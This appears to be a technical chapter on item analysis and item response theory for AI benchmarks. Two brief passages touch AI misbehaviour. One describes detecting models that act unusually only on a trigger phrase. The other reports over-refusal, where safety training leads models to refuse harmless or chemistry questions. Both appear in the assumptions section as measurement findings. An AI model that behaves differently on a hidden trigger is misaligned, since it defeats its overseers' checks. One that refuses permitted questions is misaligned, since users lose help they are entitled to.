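All these statistics depend on which models were tested. If the analyst had tested only M1 to M4, Q2 would not discriminate, because all four models get it right. Each of these models gets exactly one of Q3 and Q5 right. Both items would have an item-rest correlation of −1.00, and the smaller matrix would not show which one is faulty.

Suppose the panel had been only M3 to M6, as it might have been before M1 and M2 existed. None of these models answers Q3 correctly, so it looks as useless as Q4, and an analyst might drop both. Q5 looks like another easy item. When M1 and M2 were later tested, the benchmark would lack Q3, the only question on which they beat M3 and M4, but would still include Q5, the one on which they do worse.

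On real benchmarks, items chosen using weaker models' answers can predict stronger models' scores less accurately than random items do. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) used 30 models' past answers to choose a tenth of the items in each of seven benchmarks, then predicted other models' full scores from those items alone. When the old and new models came from the same population, their best method had a typical error of 1.9 percentage points, against 3.5 for a plain average over randomly chosen items. When they chose items using models from the weaker half and predicted the scores of the top 30%, their method's error rose to 11.4 points, against 3.8 for random items.

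Part of that failure comes from the prediction formula, which they also fitted to the weaker models. But a method that only selects and weights items, without such a formula, still went from 4.9 to 11.7 points. Leaving out a whole family of models, such as all of Meta's, made almost no difference to their best method, so the failure comes more from the difference in strength than from the models being unfamiliar.

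*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tested 11 methods on 19 benchmarks and reached a similar result. When the new models were more accurate than the old ones, none of the previously published methods consistently beat a simple average over random items. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests a technique that judges models in pairs and calibrates the results on reference models. Removing the stronger reference models did much more damage than removing the weaker ones.

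Item statistics transfer poorly between models and people. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) compares discrimination estimated from language models' answers to reading questions with discrimination measured on human test takers. Among questions at the same language level, the rank correlation was 0.231.

Published item statistics should be accompanied by the names and dates of the models tested, because the results depend on those models. If no model answered an item correctly in 2023, that doesn't show that the item is broken or that current models would fail it. Similarly, high discrimination in 2023 doesn't show that an item separates today's best models. Old statistics can still help reviewers find questions with wrong answer keys, since a reviewer can confirm the error by reading the question, whichever models were tested. Before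 dropping an item for poor discrimination, a benchmark maker should recompute the statistic on models similar to those the benchmark will compare.

### OpenEval

Recomputing is possible only if someone has kept the item results. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, the later version of Jiang and colleagues' paper, argues that evaluators should publish these results by default, along with the items, the models' responses and the test conditions. Every benchmark run produces this data, but evaluators routinely discard it once they have the average score.

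To show that publication is practical, the team built OpenEval, a public archive in a single format. According to the latest version of the paper, it holds more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 items from 444 models. This averages about 67 responses per item, but the number of models per dataset ranges from 11 to 252. The February draft gave over 225,000 items and 8 million responses, so figures quoted from it are out of date. According to Open Eval Commons, which hosts the data, contributors have since offered more, including 25 models' answers to 2,074 items from the DocHop benchmark.

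The paper's main example compares 567 MMLU items, answered by 66 models from before November 2023, with 1,000 MMLU-Pro items, answered by 72 models from after June 2024. Many MMLU-Pro items had already become easy. On 373 of them, at least 80% of the models, but not all, were right. Another 22 had the same result for every model. The average item-rest correlation, calculated from the published group means, was about 0.46 for MMLU-Pro and 0.23 for MMLU.

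This fits Wang and colleagues' aim of making MMLU-Pro less noisy, but the two benchmarks were run on different panels of models. The researchers tried to make the comparison fairer by matching items with similar proportions of correct answers. MMLU-Pro was ahead in all five difficulty bands, clearly in three. Item difficulty alone therefore doesn't explain the result. The difference in panels still could, and ruling that out would require running the same models on both benchmarks.

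The 373 easy items had a mean correlation of 0.50, which is very good by most of the classroom scales. These items separate the weakest of the 72 models from the rest but can do little to distinguish among the best.

The researchers sorted the 66 MMLU models into six equal groups by rest score (their score on the other items) and plotted the proportion in each group that answered a given item correctly. For one item with a correlation of 0.84, this proportion rose with rest score. On another item, with a correlation of −0.45, some models that did well on the rest of the benchmark did worse than weaker models.

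They also found a fault shared by many items in a test of basic deduction from the bAbI set. A typical item says which animals fear which, gives the species of several named characters, and asks what one of them is afraid of. The researchers grouped the roughly 1,000 items by which models tended to get them right. The groups matched the answers almost exactly. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 "wolf" items fell into another. Models seem to differ partly in which animal they tend to name, perhaps because common sense suggests wolves are something to fear. In a test like this, that tendency distorts the rest score too, so item-rest correlations alone could miss the problem.

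The researchers checked how much their MMLU-Pro statistics depend on the panel of models. They drew 1,000 random samples of 72 models from a larger pool of 122 and recomputed the statistics for each sample. On average, the new discrimination values correlated with the original ones at 0.97, and the proportions correct at 0.99. Removing any one developer's models changed the results little. Paquin and Jain found similar stability on MMLU, where item difficulty estimates from two random halves of their 1,000 models correlated at 0.99.

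These results are consistent with the failures on stronger models. A random sample has roughly the same mix of strong and weak models as the pool, so it tests for chance variation but is a weak test of the effect of a shift in ability. Many models are also closely related. Paquin and Jain's 1,000 models include only 869 distinct sets of weights and 50 combinations of base family and size, so each half of the panel contains close copies of models in the other.

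Chance variation alone can change how a single item is rated. In the random samples, the 90% interval for an item's discrimination was 0.23 wide on average. An item measured at 0.20 could plausibly have a discrimination from about 0.09 to 0.31, a range that runs from "delete or revise" to "good" on the Hopkins and Stanley scale.

### The risk of leaking the questions

The main objection to publishing items is that they end up in training data, after which a high score may reflect memorization. Jacovi and colleagues argued in 2023 that benchmark makers should encrypt test data or restrict access to it instead of uploading it in plain text. *Chapter 6 Item Analysis for Educational Achievement Tests (Exams)*, an open textbook chapter, likewise warns that "once a test is 'out' it's out", and notes that large exams such as the SAT try out some new items every year.

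Jiang and colleagues reply that secrecy also hides misuse. If everyone knows which items exist, developers can filter them out of training data and outsiders can look for signs that they failed to. This argument is persuasive for developers who want to filter, but less so for those who don't, because publication gives them a copy of the test. Jiang and colleagues also suggest keeping some items back, checking who gets access, or publishing after an embargo, but they concede that nobody has yet shown how well these safeguards would balance openness against leaks.

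Much of the benefit of item analysis does not require publishing the questions. Every statistic in the worked example comes from the table of ones and zeros. A benchmark maker could release that table with anonymous item numbers, and outsiders could recompute the statistics for any panel they chose. However, they could not find out why an item's statistics are abnormal. Researchers found the bAbI fault, for instance, only because they could see the answers. A reasonable compromise is to publish the table immediately and let approved reviewers read the flagged items.

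Cost is a smaller obstacle. The responses already exist, so releasing them requires no new model runs. Someone still has to convert and check the files and keep paying for the archive.

### When low discrimination is no fault

The cut-offs are meant for tests that rank test takers. A mastery test measures whether each test taker meets a fixed standard, and it can do that well even if everyone passes. Baylor College of Medicine's *Psychometrics 101* accepts a proportion correct of 1.00, or a discrimination of zero, for items meant to measure mastery. EdTech Books' *Item Statistics and Analysis* warns that discrimination statistics may not be very useful for such tests.

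Suppose Q1 asks whether to pour concentrated acid into water or water into the acid. Every model answers it correctly, so it doesn't help rank the six models. It is still essential for deciding whether a model may advise students in a laboratory, and deleting it would leave the next model untested on a basic safety rule. Q4 could belong in the same test if its answer key is right, because it would show that no model yet meets that part of the standard. Q5 would still need checking, since it is odd for the strongest models to fail a requirement that the weakest ones meet.

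Mastery items still vary in quality, which can be measured in other ways. *A Comparison of Three Bases for Determining Item Discrimination* (Gordon, 1976) compared the usual index with two alternatives: the difference in results before and after teaching, and the difference between experts and novices. The choice of measure affected which items were selected. With true-false questions, both alternatives favoured items whose correct answer was "false", while the usual index stayed closer to the original balance of true and false answers.

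Low discrimination can also be harmless in a ranking test that covers several subjects. In a mostly mathematical benchmark, the rest score largely measures mathematics, so a sound chemistry item may correlate with it only weakly. Deleting every such item raises the average discrimination but removes chemistry from the benchmark. Computing the rest score within each subject avoids this, as long as the subject has enough items to give a usable score.

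## Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) is meant to separate an item's difficulty from the strength of the AI models tested, since both affect the proportion of correct answers. It assigns each model an ability score and each item a difficulty score, and a formula converts the two scores into the probability of a correct answer. If the formula is right, an item has the same difficulty whether weak or strong models take the test, and analysts can compare models that answered different items.

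### From one parameter to four

The simplest version is the one-parameter logistic model, or 1PL, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. The probability that a model of ability θ correctly answers an item of difficulty b is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A model's chance of answering an item correctly depends only on the gap between the model's ability and the item's difficulty. The chance is 50% when the two are equal, 73% when ability is one unit higher, and 98% when it is four units higher. Each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e, or about 2.7.

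The scale has no natural zero, because adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities the same. Analysts therefore have to choose one, often by setting the panel's mean ability to 0. In versions that include discrimination, they often also set the standard deviation to 1, so an ability of 3 means three standard deviations above that panel's average. The same model would get a lower number in a stronger panel.

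The 1PL ranks models in the same order as their raw scores when every model has answered every item. The best-fitting ability is the value of θ at which the expected number of correct answers equals the actual number, so models with equal scores get equal abilities. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compared 1PL abilities with raw scores on Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments, and found a correlation of 0.99 and identical rankings. The 1PL is more useful when models have answered different items, since a raw percentage would then favour whichever model was given the easier ones.

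The two-parameter model (2PL), which Allan Birnbaum introduced in 1968, adds a discrimination a for each item:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

A larger *a* makes the curve steeper around *b*. With *a* = 2, a model one unit above the item's difficulty has an 88% chance of answering correctly, and a model one unit below has a 12% chance. With *a* = 0.5, the chances are 62% and 38%.

Under the 2PL, two models with the same score can receive different ability estimates, because each correct answer counts in proportion to the item's discrimination. If three items have difficulty 0 and discriminations of 2, 1 and 0.5, a model that misses only the third has a best-fitting ability of 1.35, while a model that misses only the first has −0.19, although both scored 67%. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) objects that researchers who switch from averages to IRT adopt a different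 theory of what capability is, often without saying so. The choice matters most when the most discriminating items measure something other than the intended ability. If those items all depend on reading tables, for example, the 2PL will give that skill extra weight in a chemistry score.

On a multiple-choice test, even a model that knows nothing gets some items right. The three-parameter model (3PL) allows for this with a floor c:

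P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

As ability falls, P now approaches c instead of 0. Blind guessing on a four-option item would give c = 0.25, and a model whose ability equals the item's difficulty would have a 62.5% chance of answering correctly. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) describes c more broadly, as covering both chance-level success and success that does not depend on knowledge. This suits language models, which do not always guess evenly. If weak models tend to choose option A, c will be above 0.25 on items whose correct answer is A and below 0.25 on others. It can also be high for a question that even the weakest models saw in training.

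The four-parameter model (4PL) adds a ceiling d, which P approaches as ability rises:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

The ceiling, which in human testing allows for careless slips by able people, can greatly change a strong model's estimated ability. Under the 1PL, a model of ability 3 should fail an item of difficulty −3 only about once in 400 attempts, so a single failure lowers its estimate sharply. A ceiling of 0.97 raises the expected failure rate to about 3%, so the same failure lowers the estimate much less.

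*Lost in Benchmarks?*, an audit of 11 benchmarks by Zhou, Huang and colleagues, calls the ceiling "feasibility". A ceiling well below 1 means that even very strong models often fail to give the official answer. The causes can be the same as for negative discrimination, such as a wrong answer key. The question may also refer to a figure that the models never received, or the marking program may reject correct answers in an unexpected format. But a low ceiling can be hard to distinguish from great difficulty. If no model in the panel is strong enough to solve an item, the data don't cover the upper part of the curve. The software then has little basis for estimating whether the curve would reach 1, so someone has to read the question to find out.

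Extra parameters always let a formula fit existing data at least as well, so analysts compare versions using measures that penalise complexity. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues did this in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) for eight safety benchmarks and up to 192 models. Their tests rejected the 1PL on all eight, because discriminations varied roughly tenfold within each benchmark. Judged by AIC, a common measure, adding a floor helped on only one benchmark and adding a ceiling helped on none. Judged by BIC, which penalises complexity more heavily, the best version was never more complex than the 2PL. However, the models wrote free-text responses, so they had no answer options to guess from. The case for a floor is stronger on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU or GPQA.

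### Fisher information

IRT also makes it possible to calculate how useful an item is for measuring a particular model. An item is useful if a small change in ability would noticeably change the chance of a correct answer. Fisher information compares the slope of the curve at a model's ability with the chance variation in its result:

I(θ) = (dP/dθ)² / [P(1 − P)]

Under the 2PL the slope is aP(1 − P), so the formula simplifies to

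I(θ) = a²P(1 − P)

When P is close to 1, the factor 1 − P is close to 0. A strong model is almost certain to answer an easy item correctly, so its success adds very little information about its ability. The table shows this for a model of ability 3 and two sets of 100 items, all with a = 1. The standard error is 1 divided by the square root of the total information.

| | Items at b = 3 | Items at b = −1 |
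|---|---|---|
| Probability of a correct answer | 0.50 | 0.982 |
| Information per item | 0.25 | 0.018 |
| Information from 100 items | 25 | 1.77 |
| Standard error of ability | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Expected score at ability 3 | 50 | 98.2 |
| Expected score at ability 4 | 73.1 | 99.3 |

An item whose difficulty suits a model's ability provides about as much information as 14 easy ones, so matching the precision of the harder set would take about 1,400 easy items. As the last two rows show, a model of ability 4 would correctly answer 23 more of the hard items than a model of ability 3, but only about one more of the easy items, a difference within chance variation.

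An ability estimate from the easy set can be much further off than its standard error indicates. A model of ability 3 has a 16% chance of answering all 100 easy items correctly. If it does, its best-fitting ability is infinite, because raising the ability always improves the fit to a perfect score. Software can avoid this by assuming in advance that extreme abilities are unlikely, but the estimate then depends heavily on that assumption.

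Greater discrimination increases an item's information only when the model's ability is near the item's difficulty. For a model with ability θ = 3, doubling the discrimination a from 1 to 2 raises the information from an item at b = 3 from 0.25 to 1. For the item at b = −1, it lowers the information from 0.018 to 0.0013, because the model becomes even more certain to succeed.

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, used HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, to simulate a training run in which a model's ability rose steadily from −7 to 7. The most informative items changed from very easy at the start to very difficult at the end. This change is the reason for adaptive testing, where a program chooses each item to suit the model's current estimated ability.

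Guessing also reduces information, because a correct answer may be luck. When a model's ability equals an item's difficulty, a guessing floor of 0.25 (four options) lowers the information from 0.25 to 0.15, while a floor of 0.10 (ten options) lowers it to 0.20. Moving from four options to ten, as MMLU-Pro did for many questions, therefore makes such an item about a third more informative, provided that models without the knowledge guess evenly among the options.

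### The assumptions

These calculations depend on three main assumptions: a single ability accounts for the results, items are independent once that ability is known, and stronger models always have a better chance of answering correctly.

The strong correlations between MMLU subjects give some support to the assumption of a single ability, but that assumption fits safety benchmarks much less well. In the study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, one factor explained 47% of the variance in models' abilities across the eight benchmarks, and three factors explained 77%. Models that did well on two of the tests of whether they refuse harmful requests tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, so a single "safety ability" would average over this trade-off.

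An analyst can instead give each model several abilities. With two abilities, the 2PL becomes P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − b)), where a₁ and a₂ measure how strongly the item depends on each ability. A question about reaction rates might depend on both chemical knowledge and arithmetic. *BenchMIRT*, from the Allen Institute for AI, uses a multidimensional version to work out which capabilities each benchmark question measures. However, Hofmann and colleagues got better results by fitting a separate one-ability 2PL to each of six benchmarks than by using a multidimensional version or a single ability shared by all six.

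Independence means that, among models of the same ability, getting one item right does not change the chance of getting another right. Near-duplicates and questions about the same passage often violate this assumption. Questions that leaked into training data from the same web page do too, because a model that has seen one has probably seen the others. The models' differing tendencies to answer "wolf" or "sheep" in the bAbI test also violate it.

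When items overlap, the calculated standard error is too small. *Enough is enough*, an essay on the diminishing returns to larger benchmarks, points out that the information from separate questions adds up only if they are independent. Suppose the 100 well-placed items came in groups of five, and the results within each group had a correlation of 0.2 after accounting for ability. By the usual formula for clustered samples, the standard error would rise from 0.20 to about 0.27, the same as for a test with about 56 independent items.

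The third assumption, a rising curve, fails on items like Q5 in the invented matrix, which only the weaker models got "right". The cause can be a wrong answer key, or safety training that makes a stronger model refuse a chemistry question that a weaker one answers. Researchers usually allow only positive values of a when fitting the 2PL, so such an item gets a discrimination near zero and looks merely uninformative. Analysts should therefore check item-rest correlations, which can be negative, before relying on the fitted values. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) checks the ordering by counting inversions, cases where a higher-ranked model does worse on an item than a lower-ranked one. Some inversions will occur by chance even if the formula is correct.

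IRT also treats ability as a stable property of the model. *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of the field by Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), notes that language models' sensitivity to prompts and settings makes this assumption harder to defend. For benchmarks in which models act as agents, Stanford AIMS Lab adds that performance depends as much on the scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps) as on the model. θ then describes the model and scaffold together, and a different scaffold could change the ranking.

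Analysts can use a person-fit statistic to find models that do not fit the formula. It compares a model's right and wrong answers with the pattern expected at its estimated ability. A model that fails easy items but passes hard ones fits poorly. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested the statistic by instructing models to be unusually cautious, either in one category of question or only when a trigger phrase appeared. It flagged at least 80% of these runs at a threshold that also flagged 10% of normal runs. It is less suited to detecting a model that behaves unusually on every question, because such a model can look like an ordinary one with a different ability.

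### Small panels and large benchmarks

Item parameters are hard to estimate for AI benchmarks because there are usually thousands of questions and far fewer models to answer them. Human exams often have thousands of test takers and a modest number of questions.

Nobody can observe abilities or difficulties directly, so software estimates both from the response matrix. One approach starts with rough abilities based on total scores and finds the curve that best fits each item. It then re-estimates each model's ability with those curves fixed, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing. This can fail when the panel of models is small. If all the stronger models get an item right and all the weaker ones get it wrong, a steeper curve always fits better, so a grows without limit. If every model gets an item right, b heads towards minus infinity.

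*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) fitted a 2PL to results from 15 models, but it failed to converge even after the researchers restrained the discriminations. Its ability estimates ranged from −15.9 to 11.1 and its difficulty estimates from −31.9 to 25.2. The 1PL did converge and preserved the original ranking perfectly. The paper treats this as a successful check, but it is a weak one because the 1PL always preserves the ranking by total score when every model answers the same items.

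The paper cites a classical recommendation of at least 200 test takers to fit a stable 2PL model. Many of the datasets in OpenEval would have fewer. Even 200 may be inadequate if the test takers are not independent, as when they are all fine-tuned from the same base model.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured how much of an item's apparent discrimination is due to chance. They randomly divided their models into two halves, chose the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half, and checked the same items in the other. On average, those items kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, two sets of harmful requests. When the researchers added priors, which pull extreme values towards more typical ones unless the data strongly support them, the figures rose to 68% and 76%. A 2PL without priors is therefore a poor way to pick the most discriminating items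 with a panel of this size, because many of the items it ranks highest are there by chance.

The broadest test of these problems comes from Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*. They took item parameters and distributions of ability from six widely used benchmarks and simulated response matrices under three common IRT models. Because they had set the true values themselves, they could check the estimates against them. They ran 18,000 simulation conditions and compared four estimation tools:

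- Marginal maximum likelihood averages over an assumed distribution of abilities while it estimates the items.
- Markov chain Monte Carlo draws many random samples of plausible parameter values.
- Variational inference replaces that sampling with a faster approximation.
- A neural pseudo-Siamese estimator, which Zhou and colleagues developed, trains a neural network with separate branches for models and items.

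Classical estimators, such as marginal maximum likelihood, can become infeasible on large benchmarks. Scalable estimators, such as variational inference, can handle the size but have given unreliable item parameters and rankings in some conditions with few models or non-normally distributed abilities. Real panels of models often have both problems. They may contain dozens of variants of a few base models and a small group of leading systems, so abilities form clusters. An analyst with a large benchmark and a small, clustered panel may therefore have no dependable way to estimate the parameters of every item.

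The software can therefore finish its calculation and still produce unreliable estimates. Before using them, an analyst can simulate a response matrix with the same number of items and a similar set of abilities, then check whether the software recovers the values used in the simulation. The number of models needed depends on how the estimates will be used, since a rough ranking of models requires fewer than a reliable discrimination estimate for each of 14,000 items.

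### Using answer probabilities

Researchers can also get more information from a small panel by recording more than whether each answer is right. Many language models assign a probability to each answer option before choosing one. Suppose two models both choose the correct option, one with a probability of 0.95 and the other with 0.40. The response matrix has a 1 for both, so it omits this difference in probability.

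Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, adapted the 2PL to use both kinds of data. Where a model's probability for the correct option is q, their method looks for parameters that minimise

−[q ln P + (1 − q) ln(1 − P)]

added up over all models and items. If q is 1 or 0, this is the ordinary 2PL calculation for a right or wrong answer, so models that do not reveal their probabilities can stay in the analysis. The method assumes that the two kinds of data have the same average. A model of a given ability should assign the correct option a probability that equals, on average, its chance of getting the item right.

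In simulations where this assumption was true, probabilities gave more precise estimates than right-or-wrong data because they vary less by chance. Adding 50 models with probability data to 100 with right-or-wrong data reduced the error in item parameters slightly more than adding another 100 with right-or-wrong data. Adding a few models with right-or-wrong data to a panel with probability data made the item estimates worse at first, because the method weights noisy and precise observations equally. With any kind of data, the uncertainty in item parameters fell with the square root of the number of models, so halving it takes four times as many models. Asking the same model again can reduce the noise in its results but does not add a new test taker.

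Takayama and Shimizu then applied the method to MMLU. They combined probabilities from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard with right-or-wrong results from HELM, a Stanford evaluation project, for a total of 6,544 models. Only 79 had HELM results, and 22 appeared in both sources. The assumption of equal averages failed for those 22. HELM scores a model's most likely answer, so a model that always assigns 0.6 to the correct option will score 100% there but average 0.6 on the leaderboard's measure. HELM results therefore tended to produce higher abilities. Converting the leaderboard's probabilities into right-or-wrong answers removed much of the gap. Abilities from the two sources are therefore not directly comparable, even though the calculation puts them on one scale.

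The results for individual subjects depend almost entirely on the leaderboard data, so this problem affects them less. Takayama and Shimizu fitted each subject separately. The table gives their results for several science and mathematics subjects and for the subject with the highest mean discrimination. The median difficulty excludes items with zero discrimination.

| Subject | Items | Mean discrimination | Items with zero discrimination | Median difficulty |
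|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school government and politics | 193 | 1.933 | 5 (3%) | −0.944 |
| College biology | 144 | 1.606 | 24 (17%) | −0.666 |
| High school chemistry | 203 | 0.684 | 85 (42%) | −0.246 |
| College chemistry | 100 | 0.503 | 38 (38%) | 0.063 |
| College physics | 102 | 0.406 | 46 (45%) | 0.814 |
| High school physics | 151 | 0.310 | 77 (51%) | 0.461 |
| College mathematics | 100 | 0.241 | 58 (58%) | 1.189 |
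| Abstract algebra | 100 | 0.174 | 46 (46%) | 2.106 |
| High school mathematics | 270 | 0.158 | 121 (45%) | 2.328 |

The three mathematics subjects at the bottom had the lowest mean discriminations of all 57 subjects. Takayama and Shimizu's formula multiplies a by 1.702, a traditional adjustment, so their values look smaller than those in the worked example. After allowing for this, an item with the mean discrimination of high school mathematics would provide at most 0.018 units of information, even for a model whose ability matches the item's difficulty. That is no more than the far-too-easy item in the worked example provides.

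The low values may reflect how the models were tested rather than flaws in the mathematics questions. In both sources, models had to answer without writing out any working. Many probably could not do several steps of algebra that way, so their answers would depend more on guessing than on mathematical skill. Models that reason at length might differ clearly on the same items. The panel is also old, with GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet among the models from HELM.

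Mathematics also fits the assumption of a single ability less well. In high school psychology, the main pattern in the results explained 64% of the variation between items, compared with 26% in abstract algebra and 21% in high school mathematics. These percentages are hard to interpret on their own because they depend on the data format. In a simulation with exactly one ability, the figure was 100% for probabilities and about 49% for right-or-wrong answers. But the real data come overwhelmingly from probabilities in every subject, so format can't explain the gap between psychology and mathematics.

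Across MMLU, 3,697 of the 14,042 items (26%) had an estimated discrimination of zero, including 667 in professional law. The method does not allow negative discriminations, so this group can include items that stronger models fail more often as well as items that all models are equally likely to answer correctly. Telling these apart requires checking the models' responses.

Difficulty has no meaning for an item with zero discrimination, because the chance of success is the same at every ability. When discrimination is just above zero, the difficulty estimate can be misleadingly extreme. The software estimates each curve from a slope s and an intercept k, using P = 1 / (1 + e^−(sθ + k)), and then calculates difficulty as b = −k/s. If k is −0.5, a slope of 0.05 gives a difficulty of 10, and a slope of 0.01 gives 50. Yet the two items behave almost identically, since both curves stay between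 about 35% and 40% for abilities (θ) between −2 and 2. Takayama and Shimizu warn that a few such items can dominate a subject's average difficulty, and therefore report medians. An analyst who sorts a benchmark by b should first set aside items with near-zero discrimination, which may otherwise appear among the hardest or easiest questions only because k was divided by a tiny number.

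## Difficulty levels and how they are checked

Item response theory can place an item on a difficulty scale only after a panel of models has answered it. Benchmark makers usually want to describe difficulty earlier, when they write or collect a question, so they attach a label such as "hard", "graduate" or "high school". Readers then take a good score on the "hard" questions as a sign of greater ability. That inference needs evidence, because "hard" can mean at least four things:

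- **Labelled difficulty** is the level the author assigns, often the school year in which pupils meet the topic.
- **Cognitive level** is the kind of thinking an item asks for, such as recalling a fact, explaining a concept or applying it to a new case.
- **Human difficulty** depends on the share of people who get the item wrong.
- **Model difficulty** depends on the share of the model panel that gets it wrong.

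Assigned difficulty levels often agree with how hard questions are for people. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* uses 793 Cambridge English reading questions, each labelled with one of four language levels. Average difficulty for human test takers, on the exam's own scale, rises from 61 at the lowest level to 64, 73 and 78 at the highest.

A question's school level may not match the complexity of the task it sets. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (Schroeder, Ambarwati and colleagues, 2026) includes "What is an ecosystem service?" among its high-school items, though the question asks only for a definition. Nobody gave the item to pupils, so its difficulty for them is unknown.

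People and models can also find different questions hard. GPT-4 did far better than human chemists on ChemBench's questions from a German certification exam. In chess, *Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024) found that models generally did worse on puzzles that human players find harder, but among the more difficult puzzles, Claude 3 Opus, a leading model of the time, did better on the harder ones.

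A question's format also affects its difficulty. In *Foundational ASSIST*, Worden, Heffernan and colleagues (2026) published 1.7 million answers by 5,000 pupils to school mathematics problems. The pupils got 70.5% right when they had to pick one option, 61.7% when they had to write the answer, and 47% to 48% when they had to select every correct option or put items in order. Each format contains different problems, so content may explain part of the gap. But offering four options gives pupils a chance of guessing correctly, which makes a question easier without changing its topic or school year.

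### Difficulty stratification

Difficulty stratification sorts items into levels and reports results for each one. Done properly, it also tests whether the levels mean anything:

1. Assign every item to a level by a written rule, without looking at the results of the models under test.
2. Run a panel of models of varied strength and compute each model's accuracy at each level.
3. Check that accuracy falls from each level to the next by more than chance would produce.
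4. Report each model's accuracy at each level, along with the number of items.

The check needs many items. For a model that scores about 80%, the difference in accuracy between two levels has a 95% margin of error of 11 percentage points with 100 items per level, and 3.5 points with 1,000. The levels should also contain a similar mix of subjects and formats, or a fall in accuracy may come from a change in subject or format rather than in difficulty.

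A check can fail even when two levels differ in difficulty, for example because every model scores near 100% on both. Under the 1PL, a model of ability 3 would score about 98% on items of difficulty −1 and 99% on items of difficulty −2. Adding weaker models to the panel would show whether the level meant to be harder is harder.

If models with middling scores do equally well on both levels, the labels do not reflect how hard the items are for models, although they may for people. In that case, scoring 80% on the upper level is not evidence of more ability than scoring 80% on the lower level. If accuracy is higher on the upper level, someone should read the items, because the lower level may contain wrong answer keys or the upper-level questions may reveal their answers.

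Lower model scores at the levels labelled harder support the order of the levels, but they don't show why the items are harder. Items labelled "complex reasoning" may be harder for models only because they are longer or have more answer options. If a benchmark's makers define hard items as those that models fail, low scores on those items follow from the definition and don't test the levels.

### A benchmark of school science

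Schroeder and colleagues built a benchmark to help schools choose a language model. They based it on the Next Generation Science Standards (NGSS), a widely used description of what American pupils should learn. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote questions and answers for 12 areas of middle-school science and 12 of high-school science. The target was 100 items per area, split almost equally among recall, conceptual and applied questions.

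Automatic filters removed near-duplicates, questions outside a set reading level and questions that a language model considered inappropriate. The pipeline rejected and replaced 4,433 middle-school and 1,770 high-school candidate questions. Three other models then judged whether each answer was correct and whether the question fitted its standard. The researchers dropped questions that all three models rejected, as well as 45 middle-school and 44 high-school questions on which the models disagreed. This left 1,078 middle-school and 1,150 high-school questions.

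Nine open-weight models answered every question three times, and another language model marked the answers. The table shows each model's score on its first attempt, from 0 to 1.

| Model | Middle school, all | Recall | Conceptual | Applied | High school, all | Recall | Conceptual | Applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120b | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
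| Gemma 4 31b | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30b | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| GPT-OSS 20b | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Llama 3.3 70b | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 3 27b | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
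| Granite 3.3 8b | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8b | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The school levels fail the check. Five models score the same on both sets, two score higher on the high-school items, and only the two weakest score lower. Those two drop by 2 points each, which is within the margin of error of about 3 points if each answer is marked right or wrong. Gemma 3 27b shows the clearest difference, scoring 4 points higher on the high-school items, which are meant to be harder, with a margin of error of about 2 points.

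A ceiling effect could explain why scores did not fall for the top three models, but it can't explain the results of models that score around 80%, which had plenty of room to do worse. The comparison is complicated by the prompts, because the models received a middle-school prompt for one set and a high-school prompt for the other.

The cognitive levels do slightly better. GPT-OSS 120b scores between 0.97 and 0.99 on every type of question, but Granite and Llama 3.1 8b score 5 to 10 points lower on conceptual and applied questions than on recall. This may be partly due to the marking, which allowed half marks for conceptual and applied answers but not for recall answers. Conceptual and applied questions shared a marking scheme, and the two weak models' scores on them differ by no more than 3 points.

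Scores varied much more by topic than by school level. When Schroeder and colleagues took the majority verdict over three attempts, Llama 3.1 8b scored 0.84 on middle-school science and 0.83 on high-school science. Within high-school science, its scores ranged from 0.66 on Earth's place in the universe to 0.96 on Earth and human activity.

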